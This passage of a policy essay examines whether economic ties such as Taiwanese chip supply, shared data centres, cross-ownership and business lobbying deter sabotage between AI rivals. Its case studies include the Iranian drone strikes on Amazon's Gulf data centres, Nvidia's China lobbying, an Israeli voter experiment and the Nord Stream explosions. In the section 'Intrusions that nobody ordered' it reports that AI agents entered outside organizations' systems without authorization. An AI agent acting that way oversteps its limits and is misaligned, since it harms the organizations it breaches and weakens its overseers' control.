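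The damage to AI could be uneven. Suppose, as an invented example, that American companies add 100 units of compute a year, 90 of them on Taiwanese chips, while Chinese companies add 30 units, only 6 of them on Taiwanese chips. If a war destroyed Taiwan's chip factories, American companies would add 10 units a year and Chinese companies 24. China would be worse off but would be adding compute more than twice as fast as the United States. A government that cared mainly about its position in the AI race could see that as an advantage.

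Existing data centres would keep running, so the effect on American AI would build up over several years. Outside AI, the Chinese and American economies would both suffer immediately. Chinese factories put Taiwanese chips into phones, cars and machinery, much of which they export, and American companies sell products built around the same chips. China's wider economy may therefore have more to lose than its AI laboratories. The shield protects Taiwan to the extent that Chinese leaders care about those other industries.

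In 2021, Jared McKinney and Peter Harris proposed a more extreme version of the idea, in which the United States and Taiwan would threaten to destroy TSMC's plants if China invaded, so that China could not capture them. But the plants depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers, so an occupier would struggle to run them even if they were intact. The threat would also be hard to believe, because carrying it out would destroy Taiwan's most valuable industry.

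### Sharing a data centre

Co-location means rivals keep their equipment in the same facility. An attacker that bombs the building loses its own chips even if no one traces the attack, whereas a chokepoint harms an attacker only if a government acts.

An attacker usually stands to lose less than the full value of its equipment. In the payoff model, chips worth 5 were enough to deter an attack that would destroy them all. But if a strike aimed at B's part of the building would destroy only half of A's chips, and A thinks there is an even chance that B would confiscate the chips in a crisis anyway, only a quarter of their value would count against attacking. A would then need chips worth 20 in the building to be deterred.

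A could lower its expected loss further by moving its work elsewhere before attacking. In Semafor's *Gulf AI infrastructure faces its first stress test* (2026), the consultant Jesse Marks suggests contracts that let operators move critical AI systems to allied countries within minutes of a disruption. That would protect customers, but it would also let an attacker save its own models and data and lose only the hardware. The deterrent would be stronger if replacement chips were scarce, because A would lose months of computing as well as the price of the chips.

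American regulation now discourages this kind of sharing. The November 2026 rule counts the computing power that a data centre provides to Chinese-owned companies, so Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to consider separating that computing power from what they provide to everyone else. If they do, Chinese and American companies will be less likely to run their models on the same machines or in the same buildings, and an attacker could then choose a facility that contained none of its own work.

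### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centres

The first large test of data centres under fire came during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran in 2026. On 1 March, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon Web Services facilities in the United Arab Emirates, and a drone that landed nearby damaged a third in Bahrain. Amazon reported structural damage, power failures and water damage from firefighting, according to FOX 11 Los Angeles' *Iranian drone strikes on Amazon data centers expose cloud industry’s vulnerability*.

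The strikes also affected companies that used the facilities. NDTV's *Drone Strikes On Middle East Data Centres Signal Pivot In Next-Gen Warfare* reports disruption to banking and flights, and attributes a two-day closure of the UAE's stock market to the data centre failures. The war would have disrupted flights and markets anyway, so it is hard to measure how much the failures contributed.

Amazon advised customers to move their work out of the region, and most of those in Bahrain had done so by the time damage to a second group of facilities took the whole Bahrain service offline in April. In September, Hindustan Times' *The Gulf’s AI Nightmare Came Courtesy of an Iranian Drone* (2026) reported that data centres in Bahrain and the UAE were still offline. Reuters' *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported that Amazon had told customers it could not restore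 its Bahrain service or one of its three UAE zones, and was still working on the other two. It had run out of ways to recover data that customers had left in Bahrain.

The strikes also affected plans for a five-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, which the Emirati company G42 is leading as a joint project with the United States. The UAE is considering spreading the facilities across the country and putting some of them underground or in blast-resistant buildings. EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026) reported in October that work on more than $100 billion of large AI projects in the Gulf has generally continued, despite a sharp rise in insurance costs.

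Iran had no known equipment in the Amazon facilities and no share in their profits, so it destroyed nothing of its own in the attack. The losses fell on an American company and its customers in Gulf states that host American military bases. Shared use among countries friendly to one another gave Iran no reason to hold back, and may have made the sites more attractive targets because one strike could hurt several opponents.

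The case does not show whether Iran would have attacked a facility in which it had its own stake. Iran might also have hesitated if the facility had contained Chinese chips, since China is an important buyer of its oil. A joint American and Chinese data centre in the Gulf could therefore have some protection against third countries that depend on either owner, but it would have little against a government or armed group hostile to both.

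Iran has since threatened the investors themselves. In late March, the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, published a list of 18 companies it might attack, including American technology firms and G42. In October, the speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, warned governments, funds and companies in the region to provide "No finance, equity, land, and energy" to AI firms that aid attacks on Iran. A Gulf fund that buys into an American AI project to strengthen its ties with Washington may therefore give Iran a reason to attack the fund.

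## Companies and investors as a lobby against hostility

Iran threatened Gulf investors because it thought they could influence what governments and companies do. Advocates of cross-ownership also assume investors have this influence, and they expect people and companies that would lose money in a conflict to press their own government to avoid one.

In the payoff model, a 25% private holding was too small to deter A because A's security ministry gave investors' losses only a fifth of their full weight. Lobbying can deter an attack by raising that weight, which would have to reach half in this example.

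### When business has influence

Lobbying is most determined when losses are concentrated. Suppose a break with a rival country would cost one chip company $5 billion and 50 million savers $100 each. The total loss is the same in both cases, but the company could justify spending millions of dollars on lobbying, while few savers would bother to write a letter. The company also needs access to decision-makers, who need a reason to listen, such as campaign donations, tax revenue or jobs.

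Other companies may lobby for the opposite policy. Anthropic argued in 2025 for stricter controls on chip sales to China, which would slow its Chinese competitors, while Nvidia argued for looser ones. Security officials may discount both as self-interested, and they have secret intelligence that companies cannot rebut. A company also cannot object to a covert operation it knows nothing about, so lobbying can make sabotage less likely only by improving relations in general.

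### Bankers and war

Kirshner (2008), in *Appeasing Bankers*, argues that financiers consistently oppose war because it threatens the economic stability they value most. He thinks Lenin was wrong that finance drove imperial expansion, and that liberals were wrong to lump bankers together with other businesses.

Bankers have been more consistent in opposing war than in preventing it. American financiers opposed the Spanish-American War of 1898, and British bankers did not support their political ally Margaret Thatcher during the Falklands crisis of 1982, but both governments went to war anyway. Kirshner's chapter on interwar Japan describes the "Defeat of Finance" as the military rose to power. Some opponents of the military's spending were murdered. Ultranationalists killed a former finance minister, Inoue Junnosuke, in 1932, and rebel army officers killed the serving one, Takahashi Korekiyo,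 in 1936.

Business lobbies can also make governments too cautious. Kirshner argues that French bankers between the world wars resisted an assertive foreign policy even when caution seemed to be against the national interest. In his view, governments that appease an opponent they should resist are often trying to satisfy their own bankers. A strong business lobby could similarly discourage a government from acting against a reckless AI project abroad.

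These bankers opposed war because a crisis would hurt their business at home, whether or not they owned anything in the enemy country. Their caution supports the idea that economic losses create a peace lobby, but not the narrower claim that cross-ownership is needed to create one. The example also concerns open war and public crises, and bankers might care much less about a secret attack that never disturbed the markets.

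### Trade with China and Congress

Research suggests that the losers from trade with China have had more influence in the United States Congress than the winners. Feigenbaum and Hall (2015), in *How legislators respond to localized economic shocks*, found that competition from Chinese imports made legislators vote for more protection on trade bills but did not change their votes on other bills. The effect was strongest where incumbents were most at risk of losing re-election.

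Kuk, Seligsohn and Zhang (2018), in *From Tiananmen to outsourcing*, compared congressional votes on China over a longer period. After 2003, members who voted against China were more likely to represent districts hurt by Chinese imports, even after accounting for party and ideology. Import competition did not explain earlier opposition to giving China normal trading terms. That opposition probably reflected concerns such as human rights, so trade gave Congress a new reason for hostility.

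These studies mainly concern local economic damage. Leung's 2025 working paper, *Firm Lobbying, Trade Rhetoric, and the Unraveling of the U.S.‑China Free Trade*, examines lobbying directly. Leung used a language model to label what companies wrote about China in 58,960 annual reports from 2001 to 2022. He also counted how often members of Congress criticized trade with China in their speeches, and linked each member to companies that had lobbied on bills the member sponsored.

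Members criticized China more when the companies lobbying them complained of Chinese government discrimination or intellectual property theft. Companies that exported to China, imported from it or invested there were less effective at silencing critics, and failed to get members to speak in favour of trade. Low stakes do not explain this, since in an average year a company that discussed China mentioned these three activities 8.8 times in total and the two complaints only 0.2 times.

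Leung's explanation is that voters respond to unfairness. A legislator can accuse a Chinese company of stealing American technology, but has little to tell voters about a company's profits from China. If he is right, an American investor in a Chinese AI laboratory would struggle to win public support in Congress, while an American laboratory whose models a Chinese company had copied would find it easier.

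The study's evidence of contact is only indirect, because it relies on lobbying on members' bills. Companies with complaints may seek out members who already dislike China, though Leung tests for this using members' earlier speeches. The study also measures speeches rather than policy, though speeches can help produce policy. In 2005 and 2006, Senators Charles Schumer and Lindsey Graham repeatedly put off a vote on a 27.5% tariff on Chinese goods while they sought action on China's currency. The bill never passed, but it gave them influence over the administration's talks with Beijing.

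### An experiment with Israeli voters

Even if companies lobby badly, shareholding might change what ordinary voters want. In *Valuing Peace*, Jha and Shayo (2019) tested this before Israel's March 2015 election. They recruited 1,345 Jewish Israelis who had voted before and randomly assigned 1,036 to receive financial assets and 309 to receive none.

Of the first group, 414 received Israeli assets, 416 received Palestinian assets, and 206 received money to invest, nearly all of them in an Israeli share index. The assets tracked an Israeli or Palestinian bank, telecoms company or broad index, and were worth about $50 or $100 at the start. For up to seven weeks, participants could buy or sell up to 10% of their holdings each week. Anyone who did not enter a decision lost that 10%, so they had a reason to follow the market.

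Jha and Shayo kept their questions about politics in separate surveys so that participants would not guess the purpose of the study. When they asked participants what researchers could learn from it, only one mentioned the election. The two groups voted almost identically in 2013 but differently in 2015. In Israel, left and right differ mainly over the conflict with the Palestinians, and the left favours restarting peace talks.

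| Vote | Control group | Assigned assets |
|---|---|---|
| Left-wing parties, 2013 | 12.6% | 13.7% |
| Right-wing parties, 2013 | 24.5% | 24.1% |
| Left-wing parties, 2015 | 24.8% | 30.9% |
| Right-wing parties, 2015 | 35.8% | 31.2% |
| Likud, the governing right-wing party, 2015 | 20.2% | 15.2% |
| Zionist Union, the main left-wing party, 2015 | 21.5% | 25.2% |

After accounting for earlier votes and personal characteristics, being assigned assets raised the left's vote share by about 6 percentage points and lowered the right's by 4.4, though the right's loss is less certain (p = 0.066). Centrist voters made up about twice as large a share of the sample as of the electorate. When Jha and Shayo adjusted for this, the left's gain fell to 4.3 points and the right's loss grew to 5.1.

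People assigned assets were also more willing to accept a Palestinian state and specific concessions such as dividing Jerusalem. Overall support for such concessions rose by roughly a tenth of a standard deviation. Views on economic policy did not move to the left, so the assets had not simply made people more left-wing. Religious voters also became more favourable to concessions, but their votes changed little, and the assets had no effect on the votes of Jewish settlers in the West Bank.

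Shareholders probably changed their votes because following the market made them think about what conflict cost the country, rather than to protect their investments. Jha and Shayo cashed out a third of the participants before election day, and these people shifted at least as much as those who still held their investments. Investments of $50 also had almost as much effect as investments of $100. Participants expected a peace agreement to help Israel's economy more, but did not expect to gain more themselves. Greater attention to the economy and higher expectations of what peace would do for it explained about 30% of the change in support for peace.

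The effect on voting intentions lasted at least a year. In April 2016, Jha and Shayo questioned 943 of the original participants again. Those assigned assets were 4.9 percentage points more likely to say they would vote for the left and 3.1 points less likely to choose the right. Their greater support for concessions was no longer statistically significant.

Palestinian assets worked about as well as Israeli ones, but for partly different reasons. People with Palestinian assets were 40 percentage points more likely than people with Israeli ones to name peaceful relations as the main influence on their assets' value. But fewer people in the Palestinian-asset group agreed to take part, and they paid less attention. The Israeli assets also rose more in price, which makes the comparison harder to interpret. The experiment gives no clear evidence that people must own part of their opponent's economy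 to become more favourable to peace.

The study also does not show that investors can act as a lobby that restrains a government. The participants were members of an internet panel, more educated and secular than other Jewish Israelis, and they reported their own votes. The study did not include Palestinians or officials who plan military operations. The assets it used were mostly in companies that do better in peacetime, and Jha and Shayo expected weaker effects from shares in companies that profit from conflict. AI companies could profit from conflict if a race leads governments to buy more of their products. A voter with shares in an American AI laboratory might then have less reason to want better relations with China.

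### Nvidia's campaign to sell to China

Nvidia should be a good test of whether a company can soften its government's policy, because it has money, access to the president and a specific interest in trade with China. In April 2025, the Trump administration stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to comply with earlier American limits. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, soon travelled to Beijing. Euro2day's *Στο Πεκίνο ο επικεφαλής της Nvidia* reports that a Chinese government trade body had invited him.

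In July, Huang met Trump and won permission to resume H20 sales, according to Dagens Næringsliv's *Nvidia-sjefen erstatter Musk som Kinas brobygger til USA*. Days later, he made his third visit to China that year. He again argued that sales would keep Chinese developers using American technology. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the decision in similar terms, saying that Washington was withholding Nvidia's best chips. In December, Trump also agreed to let Nvidia sell China the more powerful H200. Observer's *Jensen Huang’s Exit Silences the Loudest Voice in U.S.-China Chip Policy* (2026) credits Huang's lobbying with helping to restore Nvidia's access to the Chinese market.

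Trump may have had other reasons for approving the chips. He wanted a trade agreement, and China was restricting exports of rare earths, so he might have made this concession without Huang. The approvals are therefore good evidence that Huang had access but weaker evidence that he changed the policy.

Congress resisted, and Republicans demanded an explanation for the H20 decision in July 2025. *The Big Picture*, by the consultancy The Asia Group, describes steady bipartisan activity on China in Congress that year, focused on technology and national security. The narrow Republican majority in the House limited how much became law. Nvidia thus had more success with the president than with Congress, which fits Leung's finding that companies benefiting from China seldom win public support from legislators.

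Selling to China also does not give Nvidia a general interest in calmer relations between China and the United States. Customers based in China provided $7.9 billion, or about 8%, of its revenue in the quarter that ended in July 2026. The rest came from other customers, including American companies whose fear of losing the AI race encourages them to buy more chips. Nvidia would lose sales if the United States sabotaged a Chinese laboratory that used its chips, but it lobbied for permission to sell to China, not for an end to the rivalry.

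### Huang's resignation

On 29 October 2026, the New York Times reported that American officials knew of Huang's connection to an executive of Megaspeed, the Singapore company under investigation over Nvidia chips, and had concluded that the executive was passing information to Beijing. China's Foreign Ministry denied it. On 8 November, Huang admitted to staff that he had been unfaithful to his wife. Nvidia's board opened an investigation into whether foreign intelligence had targeted him. On 11 November, the Times reported another relationship, with an Nvidia executive who reported to him, and he resigned the next day. The Tribune's *What we know after Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO* also reports both relationships and the resignation.

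The alleged link to Beijing may not be why his career ended, since a chief executive can lose the job just for a relationship with a subordinate. The spying allegation is unproven. Nvidia said it had "no reason to believe" that anyone had compromised its secrets or national security. According to Review Nepal's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns Amid U.S. Scrutiny Over Chip Export Controls*, the authorities in Singapore found too little evidence to prosecute the Megaspeed executive for espionage, and Megaspeed denies breaking American export rules.

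The allegation still helped Nvidia's opponents. The Republican chairs of three House committees asked Huang to attend a closed briefing. Eastern Eye's *The end of an era at Nvidia* reports that Democratic senators Elizabeth Warren and Chris Coons told the Commerce Department to preserve its records of Nvidia's dealings with China. Trump defended Huang as "an honorable guy" four days before he resigned. U.S. limits on Chinese companies' remote access to American chips took effect a week after the resignation, but officials must have been preparing them well before the scandal.

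### Whether a visible stake helps the lobbyist

Nvidia's Chinese sales gave Huang a reason to lobby and may have made him more useful to a president who wanted commercial deals. They also gave his critics a simple reason to doubt him, whatever the merits of his case. After newspapers reported an alleged intelligence operation, the debate shifted from whether the policy was wise to whether Nvidia was a security risk.

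A large, visible stake in a rival probably helps a lobbyist in ordinary trade disputes but discredits them in a security crisis, when restraint matters most. Nvidia is only one company, and its scandal involved much more than its sales. But Leung's results suggest that companies with interests in China had trouble winning open support even in calmer years.

Investors whose losses would come from a general fall in the market may be more believable, because they are harder to accuse of serving the other side. A pension fund with no Chinese assets could oppose a confrontation because it would hurt American savers. But losses spread over millions of people rarely produce an organized campaign. Wall Street banks, which earn fees from Chinese share sales, have a more concentrated interest but would face the same suspicion as Nvidia.

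### The Chinese side

Beijing has treated American executives as a way to influence Washington. In 2018, Elon Musk met China's vice-president in the leadership's guarded compound. Eighteen months later, the first cars left the Shanghai factory that Tesla had built with Chinese subsidies and finance. When Musk fell out with Trump in 2025, Huang appeared to replace him as Beijing's favoured contact, according to Dagens Næringsliv. The newspaper quotes Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute as saying that China's leaders see business figures as a counterweight to Washington's hawks. Beijing's interest in these executives also gives American officials a reason to distrust them.

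Washington has no similar channel into Beijing. Chinese companies can lobby privately through ministries and local governments, but challenging the party in public is dangerous. In November 2020, regulators halted the share sale of the payments company Ant Group shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticized financial regulation in a speech. When China banned imports of some Nvidia chips in May 2026, developers who wanted them could not campaign against the decision as openly as Nvidia had campaigned against Washington's.

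A one-party state can also ignore companies that want more hostility, so China's leaders could make peace without facing the kind of opposition that Nvidia met in Congress. But this helps only if the leaders already want peace, because private Chinese investors in American AI companies would have little power to persuade them. This is consistent with Ito's finding that trade restrains authoritarian governments less than democratic ones. Shares that the Chinese state owned directly would avoid this problem.

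## Whether a stake deters covert sabotage

Companies and voters can't object to a covert attack they don't know about, as they could to a war or a tariff. Secrecy also changes which economic ties can hold a government back.

In an open war everyone knows who attacked, so the attacker loses trade, faces sanctions and may lose any property it has in the victim's country. The chance of identification in the payoff model is then 100%. State A would lose 21 from the attack in the earlier example and gain 12, so it would hold back even if it owned no shares. If B has only a 30% chance of identifying A, A's expected loss falls to 7 and the attack is worthwhile. Economic ties can therefore deter open hostility without deterring covert hostility.

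| Cost to the attacker | Depends on identification? | How the attacker might avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Retaliation, sanctions, lost trade, confiscated shares | Yes | Deny involvement or work through others |
| Fall in the value of its shares in the target | No | Sell or hedge first, or cause only a delay |
| Damage to its own equipment at a shared site | No | Move its work elsewhere first |
| Loss of goods that the target supplies | No | Build up stocks first |

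### Entanglement as cyber deterrence

Joseph Nye's *Deterrence and Dissuasion in Cyberspace* (2017) gives the best-known account of harms that an attacker suffers even if it is never identified. It lists four ways to discourage an attack: threatening punishment, building defences that deny the attacker any benefit, entanglement, and norms against certain kinds of attack. Entanglement means that an attack also harms the attacker, so it can deter even if the victim has no defences and never retaliates. Nye argued that difficulty in identifying attackers weakens the threat of punishment much more than the other three.

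One of his examples is a Chinese cyberattack on the American power grid, which would damage China too because the two economies are so closely linked. But he accepted that a precise attack on a minor economic target might do the attacker little harm, and that North Korea has little to lose because it trades so little. An attack on one AI laboratory is closer to the precise attack. It might barely affect China's economy, so China would lose more from the attack if it held shares in the laboratory than it would through trade alone.

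Farrell and Newman's objection that dependence is often lopsided applies to shares as much as to trade. In Harknett and Nye's *Correspondence* (2017), the political scientist Richard Harknett went further and questioned the whole framework of deterrence. His wider work describes cyberspace as a place where rivals are in constant contact and probe each other. If he is right, a stake would have to discourage a stream of small intrusions, each of which costs shareholders almost nothing.

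Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, a review of Nye's article, suggests that the most important question may be how effective cyber operations are. If they rarely achieve much, a government might avoid them for that reason alone, and it would be hard to tell whether entanglement had also deterred it.

### Selling or hedging before an attack

Suppose A owns 25% of B's project and thinks there is an even chance that B will honour the shares. The attack in the example would then reduce the expected value of A's shares by 5, which is just enough to deter A. If A first sells four-fifths of its shares, the expected loss on the rest is only 1, so the total expected cost of the attack falls to 8 and the attack is worthwhile again.

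A large sale shortly before an attack is also a clue. If the sale raised B's chance of identifying A from 30% to 50%, A's expected cost would rise to 12 and cancel the gain. A could sell gradually to avoid suspicion, but it would have to plan the operation far in advance and give up future profits on the shares even if it later called off the attack.

Hedging is harder to notice than selling. A could keep all its shares and buy a contract that pays out if their price falls. B would see the shares and feel reassured, although A would no longer lose money if the price fell. If the contract covered more shares than A owned, A would profit from the attack. A ban on selling does not prevent this unless it also covers hedging.

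Hedging requires someone to take the other side of the bet. A counterparty is easier to find for a listed company such as Anthropic than for a private laboratory, whose shares rarely change hands. The traders who lost money would want to know who had bet against them, and market regulators could search the records. A government that traded through several intermediaries might still escape notice, but each intermediary could expose it.

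### The agency that attacks and the fund that pays

Nye describes a 2009 dispute within the Chinese government that shows how a financial stake can restrain a state. The People's Liberation Army called for selling dollars in response to American arms sales to Taiwan, much as the general in Drezner's testimony did. The central bank warned that China would lose heavily, and the government sided with the bank.

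The bank could object because it knew about the proposal. An intelligence agency planning sabotage has a reason not to consult the sovereign wealth fund that owns shares in the target, since telling more people makes a leak more likely. If the agency warns the fund, the fund can sell its shares, but its trades might expose the operation. If the agency keeps quiet, the fund's potential loss affects the decision only if a leader with authority over both the agency and the fund considers it. Nye noted that some Chinese military cyber units might weigh the consequences of an attack differently from economic officials, and that by 2015 the Communist Party seemed to be considering how to manage such differences.

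Hiring outsiders further separates the people who carry out an attack from those who lose money because of it. The political scientist William Akoto writes in the Irregular Warfare Initiative's *Secret Cyber Wars* that hackers for hire play a growing part in states' economic espionage. A hired hacker does not lose money when the client's sovereign wealth fund does. Using hired hackers also makes it harder for the victim to prove that a government was responsible.

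### Attacks that only cause delay

A saboteur may only want time to catch up. Suppose an attack delayed all of B's profits by six months without reducing them. If investors require a return of 10% a year, the delay would lower the value of B's project by just under 5%. With an effective stake of 12.5%, A would lose about 0.6, compared with 5 in the original example.

If a six-month delay were worth 12 to A's security, as much as the original attack, no shareholding could deter the sabotage. Even if A owned the whole project, it would lose less than 5 on its shares, and its total cost would still be below 12. Shareholders would lose more if customers left during the delay or a competitor overtook B, but A's own laboratory might be one of those competitors, which would offset some of A's loss.

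This is a serious weakness if small leads matter, as Hendrycks and Khoja expect. A delay that investors would hardly notice over the life of a company could decide which country first automates AI research.

### Access that comes with ownership

A stake can also make an attack easier. A partner with a board seat may learn how a project protects itself, and a supplier or joint owner may have staff on site. The American government has long taken this risk seriously. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States reviews foreign purchases of American companies, and *Trade regimes as a tool for cyber policy* finds that cybersecurity was at least part of the reason for blocking some Chinese acquisitions.

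In the payoff example, suppose access let A lower B's chance of success by 0.6 instead of 0.4. The effective stake needed to deter A would rise from 12.5% to about 18%. But access also narrows the list of suspects. If that raised B's chance of identifying A to 50%, a stake of about 12% would be enough to deter A. Access is therefore most dangerous when so many partners have it that none stands out as a suspect. A passive stake avoids most of this problem because it gives the owner no information or entry.

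### Trade and state-sponsored hacking

There is little statistical evidence on covert attacks, but Akoto (2021), in *International trade and cyber conflict*, studied how trade affects a state's tendency to launch them. He related state-sponsored cyberattacks to inter-industry trade, in which countries exchange different products, such as aircraft for coffee, and to intra-industry trade, in which they exchange similar ones, such as cars for cars. His theory was that the mix of a country's trade reflects how much proprietary knowledge it lacks compared with others.

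Higher levels of inter-industry trade were associated with more state-sponsored attacks, while higher levels of intra-industry trade were associated with fewer. Neither effect grew steadily, because each varied with that type of trade's share of total trade. States with many high-tech industries, such as aerospace, computers and pharmaceuticals, were also more likely to engage in cyber espionage.

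If this pattern holds for AI, the chip and rare earth trade between the United States and China is the wrong kind to deter sabotage, because each country sells something the other struggles to make. Trade in similar AI services between laboratories in different countries would be closer to the kind Akoto links with fewer attacks. But he studied trade rather than ownership, and countries that exchange similar products may be friendlier for other reasons.

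In an article for Asia Times, Akoto accepts that dependence gives a country some motive to steal technology, but argues that rivalry matters more. He therefore expects that cutting trade ties would not protect American innovations and might make hacking worse. This is a reason for caution about economic separation, but it doesn't follow that closer ties would stop attacks between governments that are already rivals.

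Much of this evidence concerns espionage rather than sabotage. A thief wants the victim's research to continue so that there is more to steal, whereas a saboteur wants it to stop. Dependence on a rival's technology could therefore encourage theft while discouraging sabotage.

In September 2015, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping promised that neither government would steal trade secrets online to help its own companies. This was the best-known attempt to limit commercial hacking by agreement. Security companies reported fewer Chinese intrusions into American businesses around that time, but the agreement does not fully explain the decline, which had begun earlier. American prosecutors had already charged Chinese military officers with hacking in 2014, and Washington had been considering sanctions. Any restraint probably owed more to the risk of public blame and punishment than to shared economic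 interests.

The agreement did not end the hacking. The Irregular Warfare Initiative describes a massive espionage operation in 2017 by APT10, a group that analysts believe has links to China's Ministry of State Security. Some of the earlier decline in hacking may reflect a shift to other agencies and quieter operations. The agreement did not cover sabotage.

### The Nord Stream explosions

The two Nord Stream pipelines, which ran under the Baltic Sea from Russia to Germany, were a large example of infrastructure shared between countries that later became hostile. Russia's state gas company, Gazprom, has a majority stake in Nord Stream AG, the Swiss-based joint venture that operates the first pipeline, according to Global Trade Review's *Nord Stream loses case against insurers after pipeline explosions*. Several European companies own almost half of the venture, according to Statement's *Nord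 Stream Loses €580m Insurance Case* (2026). The second pipeline never went into use, and Gazprom owns all of the company behind it.

Before the attack, the first pipeline carried about half of the gas Germany needed each year for energy, according to *BGH StB 60/25* (2025), a decision by Germany's highest criminal court. Russia earned revenue, Germany received fuel, and investors on both sides shared the profits. Germany froze the second pipeline shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, and Russia still cut off the gas in the first pipeline later that year. Several weeks after the cutoff, on 26 September 2022, explosions destroyed three of the four pipes.

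After the Nord Stream explosions, Western suspicion first fell on Moscow, while Vladimir Putin blamed the United States and Britain, according to DC News' *Fost ofițer ucrainean, acuzat de aruncarea în aer a conductelor Nord Stream* (2026). Denmark and Sweden closed their investigations. German investigators eventually focused on the crew of a chartered yacht and matched a passport photograph from Polish border records to a Ukrainian officer, Serhii Kuznietsov. Italian police arrested him in August 2025, almost three years after the explosions.

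In a pretrial custody ruling in December 2025, the Bundesgerichtshof found it highly probable that a foreign state had commissioned the Nord Stream attack. Prosecutors filed charges on 30 June 2026, according to European Pravda's *Germany* (2026), and believe Kuznietsov acted on the orders of Ukrainian state authorities, according to Ford's *Nord Stream blast ordered by Ukraine, say German prosecutors* (2026). His trial opened in Hamburg on 14 October and should last until February, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Germany puts Ukrainian on trial over Nord Stream sabotage* (2026). He and the Ukrainian government deny involvement.

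Courts have disagreed about the legal consequences of a state's involvement. In October 2025, a Polish judge refused to extradite another suspect, calling the attack an act in a "just war", according to UNN's *Nord Stream case* (2025). The Bundesgerichtshof held that a soldier's immunity does not cover covert sabotage directed by a foreign state. Italy's highest court rejected Kuznietsov's claim to such immunity, partly because no Ukrainian authority had acknowledged the operation, according to the Ukrainian news site Babel. A government that protects itself by denying an operation can thus leave its agents open to prosecution.

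In July 2026, a London court ruled that insurers did not have to pay Nord Stream AG for the sabotage of its pipelines, according to Solicitors Journal's *Nord Stream v Lloyd's* (2026). The company had claimed up to €580 million, but its policies excluded losses resulting from war. The experts in the case agreed on only three or four possible culprits: Russia, the United States, Ukraine or a Ukrainian group acting without the state. The judge found that the war was a significant cause whichever of them was responsible, so the court did not need to identify the culprit.

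That ruling affects deterrence because insurance works like a hedge. A shareholder who can claim compensation for sabotage loses little from carrying it out. Policies that exclude war leave the loss with the shareholders, including innocent co-owners, who then have less reason to invest in a shared facility.

The Hamburg court estimated that repairs would cost each company several hundred million euros, while the pipelines had cost €7.4 billion and €9.5 billion to build, according to finanzen.at's *Strafsenat lehnt Nebenklage von Nord Stream AG ab* (2026). If repairs cost €500 million for each pipeline, an attacker that owned 20% of both would have lost about €200 million, which would matter little to a country fighting for its survival. The pipelines were also earning nothing at the time, and a shareholder at war with the majority owner could not expect dividends.

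German prosecutors say the group wanted to stop gas deliveries permanently and keep Russia from using the revenue to pay for its war, according to Offshore Engineer's *German Prosecutors Charge Ukrainian in Nord Stream Blasts Case* (2026). If they are right, income from the shared asset motivated the attack. Joint ownership between Russian and European companies gave Ukraine no reason to protect the pipelines, just as the owners of the Gulf data centres shared no interests with Iran. A data centre that the United States and China owned together could become a target for a third country that feared what either would do with the profits or the computing power.

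Ukraine had a great deal to lose if Germany identified it as the attacker, because it relied on German support in the war. If its government approved the operation, it either expected to escape blame or thought Germany would not abandon it. Germany has put a suspect on trial but remains one of Ukraine's closest allies. In August 2026, DW quoted Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying it was very important "not to lose our partnership". A close relationship can therefore protect an attacker as well as restrain it, because the victim may value the relationship too much to punish the attack.

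Russia is a weaker test of whether owners protect their own property. If it destroyed the pipelines, its majority stake failed to prevent the attack. But nobody has established that it did, and by cutting off the gas it had already shown that it would give up the income to apply political pressure. The case as a whole provides little evidence about how a rival would treat a working project in peacetime if it owned a valuable share. It is better evidence that a stake stops protecting a project once politics has made the project unprofitable.

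### Doubts about detecting a rival's progress

Attribution concerns an attack that has already happened, but MAIM also requires a state to detect that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough. Within weeks of the proposal's publication, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of RAND assessed it and its implications for AI policy in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*.

Barnett and Scher think that mutual threats can be stable only if states can monitor and disrupt each other's projects. Both conditions probably hold while training the best models takes many thousands of advanced chips, but that could change. Security would also have to be strong enough to keep out terrorists and criminals but weak enough for rival governments to monitor the projects and intervene. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war under such threats as high.

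Ownership could help with the first condition if it came with a right to information, which a passive stake would not provide. A government that received regular reports from a rival's project would have less need to guess, and might be less likely to attack because of a false alarm.

### Intrusions that nobody ordered

A victim that traces an intrusion to a rival's computers can no longer assume that a person decided to attack. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that their own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, had entered outside organizations' systems without authorization.

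This could weaken deterrence, because a government that ordered an attack could blame a faulty agent. Suppose B still has a 30% chance of tracing the attack to A, but can prove intent in only a third of those cases and retaliates only then. A's expected cost in the payoff example falls from 7 to 3, and the effective stake needed to deter A rises from 12.5% to 22.5%. If B retaliated without proof of intent, it would avoid this problem but might start a conflict over an accident.

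A stake in a rival cannot deter an AI agent that attacks the rival without being told to. It can still give the agent's developer, or the developer's government, a financial reason to supervise agents more carefully, because damage to the rival lowers the value of the stake whether or not the intrusion was deliberate. That incentive would be strongest if the developer itself owned the shares, since the people responsible for controlling the agents would work for the company that lost money.

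## What the freezes and seizures of 2022 showed

How strongly a stake restrains its owner depends on h, the chance that the stake still pays out when it matters. The payoff examples assumed a value for h. The treatment of foreign assets after Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 is the best recent evidence of what h might be in practice. Russia's central bank held large reserves in Western countries, Western companies owned factories and shares in Russia, and each side then blocked much of the other's property.

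### The freeze on Russia's reserves

Central banks hold reserves, mainly foreign bonds, bank deposits and gold, to support their currency and pay for imports. Russia had more than $600 billion in reserves when it invaded Ukraine on 24 February 2022. Within days, the EU, the United States and their allies froze roughly $300 billion of this by barring transactions with Russia's central bank. Russia still owned the frozen assets but could not use or sell them.

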